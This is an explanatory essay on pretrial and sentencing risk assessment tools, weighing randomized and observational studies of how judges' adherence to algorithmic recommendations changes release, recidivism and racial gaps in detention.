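The strongest evidence that following the recommendations would help comes from a RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), which compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent did so less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent more than 70 percent of the time.

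Judges who followed the recommendations at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at low rates. Recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. The researchers conclude that if the judges with low rates followed the recommendations more often, more people could go free and racial disparities would decline, without affecting public safety.

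The recidivism result covers everyone assigned to a judge, including the people the judge detained, so if the stricter judges' extra detentions had prevented many crimes, their defendants should have had a lower recidivism rate. This comparison is only fair if both groups of judges saw similar defendants. They may not have, because the area a judge represents helped predict how often the judge followed the recommendations.

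Judges often deviated because they penalized criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did, as judges in New York City seem to do. Where Black defendants have longer records on average, that extra penalty falls on them more often, which may explain why the racial gap shrinks when judges follow the recommendations more often.

The racial gap in detention can also shrink without any change in the relative treatment of Black and white defendants. Suppose that, among defendants recommended for release, a strict judge detains 60 percent of Black defendants and 50 percent of white defendants, while a lenient judge detains 18 and 15 percent. The lenient judge detains a smaller share of Black defendants, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 3, but both judges detain Black defendants 1.2 times as often as white defendants.

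It's less clear that the tool's advice would make judges who rarely follow it behave like those who often do. A judge who often follows it may just be lenient. About half of the variation in how often judges followed the recommendations was unrelated to any judge characteristic that Anwar and colleagues observed.

Results from places that adopted a tool are mixed. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it switched to the Public Safety Assessment in 2014, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The county changed other policies at the same time. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that detention became shorter or that release without payment became more common after a large county in the southeastern United States adopted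 a tool. They attribute this largely to judges, who often replaced the recommendation with something more punitive, such as money bail.

### What Dane County judges did when they saw the tool

Dane County ran a randomized trial, which avoids the problem of comparing different judges. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. If the number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout with the Public Safety Assessment scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. If it was odd, the judge decided without the printout. The number had nothing to do with the defendant, so the two groups of cases were similar.

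Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, counting only each person's first arrest. Staff calculated a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge had not seen the recommendation. The percentages below come from their case counts. Wisconsin calls release on recognizance a signature bond.

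| | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended a signature bond | 64% | 65% |
| Judge followed that recommendation | 85% | 89% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| All defendants given a signature bond | 75% | 74% |

Judges followed the tool's recommendations more often when they could see them. They set cash bail less often when the tool recommended release, and they granted fewer signature bonds when it recommended cash bail. These changes nearly canceled out, so the overall share of people released without bail hardly changed.

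The trial's results by race compare white defendants with all non-white defendants, rather than with Black defendants alone. An earlier paper by Imai and colleagues on the same cases lists the decisions for each group, which give these rates:

| Share given a signature bond | Non-white | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the tool | 72.7% | 76.6% | 3.9 points |
| Judge saw the tool | 73.7% | 75.0% | 1.3 points |

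The gap was smaller when the judge saw the tool, but each of the four groups has only about 440 to 510 people, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The gap in this trial was also small to begin with, so it had little room to shrink.

Imai and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, between people who would behave the same way under the same bail decision. They sorted defendants into those who would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided, those who would get into trouble only if released, and those who would get into trouble either way. Nobody can observe a person's type directly, so the researchers estimated it from age, criminal record and other recorded facts. They found that the tool had little effect on racial differences within these types, but it appeared to widen a difference between men and women by making judges more lenient toward women and stricter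 toward men with high scores.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover all 30 months of the trial and two years of follow-up. The tool changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent got a signature bond when the tool was available and 58 percent when it was not. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

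Making the tool available had no statistically significant effect on any measure of racial fairness, though the county had looked into risk tools partly because of concern about racial disparities. It also had no statistically significant effect on the number of days people spent in jail, missed court dates, or new crimes. About 28 percent of people had a new criminal case when the tool was available, compared with 27 percent when it was not.

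Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations, neither of them certain. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seems to have had little influence on behavior. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would have behaved differently depending on the bail decision, so a tool that helps with that decision could do very little to improve outcomes.

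### What if the tool had decided alone?

An experiment that shows judges a recommendation doesn't test what would happen if they always followed it. In the Dane County cases, the tool recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants, while judges set it for about 25 percent. Following every recommendation would therefore have increased the use of cash bail by almost half.

That might be reasonable if the extra bail went to people who would otherwise miss court or commit crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this by estimating how often the tool and the judge would each impose unnecessary bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have attended court and committed no crimes on a signature bond.

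Nobody knows how the people with cash bail would have behaved without it, but the researchers can still limit the range of possible answers. In about 21 of every 100 cases where the judge didn't see the tool, the judge granted a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail. Court records show how those defendants behaved. In about 9 others, the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, so we don't know how those defendants would have behaved without cash bail.

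If 15 of the 21 stayed out of trouble (an invented number), the tool would have imposed unnecessary bail on all 15. It would have spared at most 9 people from unnecessary bail, for a net increase of at least 6 unnecessary bails per 100 cases compared with the judge's decisions.

In the real data, the researchers found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants. For this group, the tool's total error rate, which also counts signature bonds for people who then got into trouble, was significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was a new crime or a new violent crime. For white defendants, the results for missed court dates and new crimes were not statistically significant. The tool was also not clearly better at identifying people who would get into trouble.

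Whether the tool or the judge did better overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed court date or a crime. The judge's decisions were preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, they were preferable even if the crime is almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. The data did not clearly favor the tool at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

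These results are about cash bail rather than detention, and some people who are given bail pay it and go home. The tool was strict partly because of the county's rule for turning scores into recommendations. A more lenient rule would have produced fewer unnecessary bails with the same scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge in every group they examined.

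### Utah's judges were much stricter than the tool

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests from a trial of the same tool in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision about release from a file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a police officer's sworn statement of a paragraph or two, any criminal record they chose to look up, and, for a randomly selected half of defendants, the tool's report.

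The tool recommended release on recognizance for about two-thirds of defendants. Judges who didn't see its recommendations released 18 percent of all defendants this way, and in 53 percent of all cases they set bail when the tool recommended release. Judges who saw the recommendations released 24 percent of defendants on recognizance. Judges' decisions matched 28 percent of release recommendations when they saw them and 20 percent when they didn't.

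The published results are not broken down by race, but 55 percent of defendants in the sample were non-white. Full compliance would have increased release on recognizance for these defendants. Judges who didn't see the tool released 18 percent of all defendants, so they released at most 33 percent of non-white defendants, even if everyone they released was non-white (18.3 divided by 55). The tool recommended release for 66 percent of all defendants, so it recommended release for at least 38 percent of non-white defendants, even if it did so for every white defendant (66 minus 45, divided by 55).

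The same arithmetic can't give the change in the racial gap, which could have widened or narrowed. It also can't give the effect for Black defendants, who were only some of the non-white people in the sample.

Utah judges' harsh deviations do not look completely arbitrary. In cases where the judge didn't see the tool, 14 percent of people given bail against a release recommendation had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 10 percent of those released in line with the tool. But the rate was 17 percent among people released against the tool's advice. The 14 percent may understate how risky the people given bail were, because some of them spent part of those two years in jail, where they could not be arrested on the street.

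The Utah paper also argues that judges need more than a risk score, which predicts what a person will do if released without bail but not whether bail would change that. Two people with the same score might need different decisions if bail would prevent one from committing a crime but only punish the other, who would commit the crime anyway. The paper proposes "triage scores" that would account for what a person would do both with and without bail. In its analysis of the Utah data, the more costly cash bail was assumed to be, the more often judges' decisions with the tool were preferable to decisions without it, mainly because judges who saw the tool set less bail.

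### Why the answer depends on the tool

The table compares how lenient the tool and the judges are in the places studied so far. "Release" means release on recognizance in New York City, Utah and Dane County, release without money bail in Kentucky, and any release before trial, including on paid bail, in the mid-Atlantic city.

| Place | Judges released | Tool recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, before the 2011 law | 32% | 90% |
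| New York City, violent felonies | 25% | 79% |
| Utah, judges who did not see the tool | 18% | 66% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 83% | 85% |
| Dane County, judges who did not see the tool | 75% | 64% |

Following the recommendations more would sharply increase release in the first three places and reduce it in Dane County. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would change who goes to jail but make little difference to the overall release rate. The Utah and Dane County courts used the same scores, and almost the same share of defendants in each were recommended for release. The effects would differ mainly because judges in the two courts make different decisions.

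The second thing to compare is how the recommendations themselves differ by race. In New York City's violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for nearly equal shares of Black and white defendants (78 and 77 percent), but judges set bail or ordered detention for 44 and 29 percent of them, respectively. We can multiply these figures to see what following every release recommendation would do:

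- Black defendants: 0.78 × 0.44 = a fall of 34 points in the share with bail or detention
- white defendants: 0.77 × 0.29 = a fall of 22 points

The racial gap in bail and detention would therefore narrow by about 12 points. This calculation does not include any effect on court attendance. The gap in actual detention would change by a different amount because some people pay their bail.

The same policy would have worked less well with the city's older form, because judges who followed all its recommendations would have produced a 9-point gap.

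Kentucky is between these two cases. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the racial gap in release without money bail would have been about 3 points. Following them only some of the time produced a gap of about 9 points. A small increase in how often judges follow the recommendations can therefore widen a gap that would nearly close if they always did. If a court persuades only its most willing judges to follow the tool, and those judges see mostly white defendants, Black defendants will gain the least.

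### Would following the tool carry over unequal policing?

Some critics oppose these tools no matter how lenient they are. When the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania was considering bail practices in Philadelphia, Koepke's *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania* urged it not to order the city to adopt one, arguing that risk tools "learn from, forecast, and reinforce long-standing racial disparities."

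Suppose that 20 percent of people released in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense, but police make an arrest for half of the offenses in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. Arrest records will then show new arrests for 10 percent of people released in the first neighborhood and 5 percent in the second. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky if it uses facts that differ between the neighborhoods, such as past arrests or convictions. The tool will look accurate when researchers check it against later arrests, because those arrests reflect the same policing.

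Risk scores may not be a neutral measure of a person's behavior, and evidence from New York City suggests that the problem can be large. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the algorithm that Arnold and colleagues tested would have released white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants, compared with a gap of roughly 4 to 5 points for the city's judges. The city did not use this algorithm, and a different cut-off might have changed its figure, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that an algorithm is fairer than a judge.

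The main reply is that a judge who ignores the score still considers the same arrests, convictions and missed court dates. If judges give these facts more weight than the tool does, their decisions reflect the effects of unequal policing more than the score does. The RAND study and Goh and colleagues' findings in New York City suggest that this is common.

However, a judge can doubt a particular record, which a score can't do. A judge who knows that police in one area make many arrests for minor drug possession can discount an old conviction from there. It is hard to say how often judges do this. In the mid-Atlantic city, only the more accurate judges tended to narrow the racial gap.

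Designers can also reduce the problem by predicting only court attendance, as New York City's tool does. A missed court date depends less on the police than a new arrest does, so this tool is less affected by unequal policing than the mid-Atlantic city's tool, whose detain recommendations depend on predicted arrests. Unequal policing can still affect New York City's tool because past convictions count against a person's score. Designers can also check recommendations by race before a court adopts them, and change the points or the cut-off, as New York City did.

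### Deviations in sentencing and child welfare

Outside bail hearings, human discretion can also widen or narrow a racial gap. Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for some nonviolent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. Following the scores more closely would reduce that kind of difference.

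A drawback of following the recommendations more is that judges could have to give up leniency toward young defendants. Judges in Virginia were often lenient toward these defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk, because they saw youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The effect on the overall racial gap would also depend on whether Black defendants had higher scores on average, which a comparison of people with equal scores doesn't show.

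In child welfare, by contrast, human decisions reduced a racial disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports the county should investigate, and an algorithm gives them a risk score for each one. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, covers four years of these decisions. If the algorithm had decided alone, the difference between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percent. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the algorithm got wrong.

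Differences between the settings could explain the contrast. The call workers make one kind of decision all day and discuss reports with a supervisor. Judges decide alone, often within minutes, and may face public anger if a released person commits a crime. The child welfare algorithm may also have had a larger racial difference to correct. Neither study can show which explanation is right, but together they rule out a general claim that people make algorithms fairer or that algorithms make people fairer.

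Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, argue that critics have focused on whether the tools are valid or biased and largely neglected how decision-makers use them. Judges may hardly use a tool at all. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020 to help them find people suitable for alternatives to prison. Critics had warned that the tool would worsen racial bias in sentencing, but it will have little effect, good or bad, if judges ignore it.

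### What systematic reviews conclude

A review of pretrial tool studies by Zottola and colleagues concludes that using the tools can reduce money bail and detention, but doesn't always do so. A 2019 systematic review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of tools used before trial and after conviction. On average, detention and other restrictive placements fell slightly after courts and agencies adopted a tool, especially for low-risk people. The reviewers rated the evidence as weak because the result was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the studies with the most serious flaws.

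Viljoen and colleagues found too few studies to say whether the tools widen or narrow racial disparities in detention. Most studies in this area measure what happens when a court adopts a tool, which combines the effect of the recommendations with the effect of judges' deviations from them. A review of such studies could find no average effect on the racial gap even if following the tool narrowed it in some courts and widened it in others.
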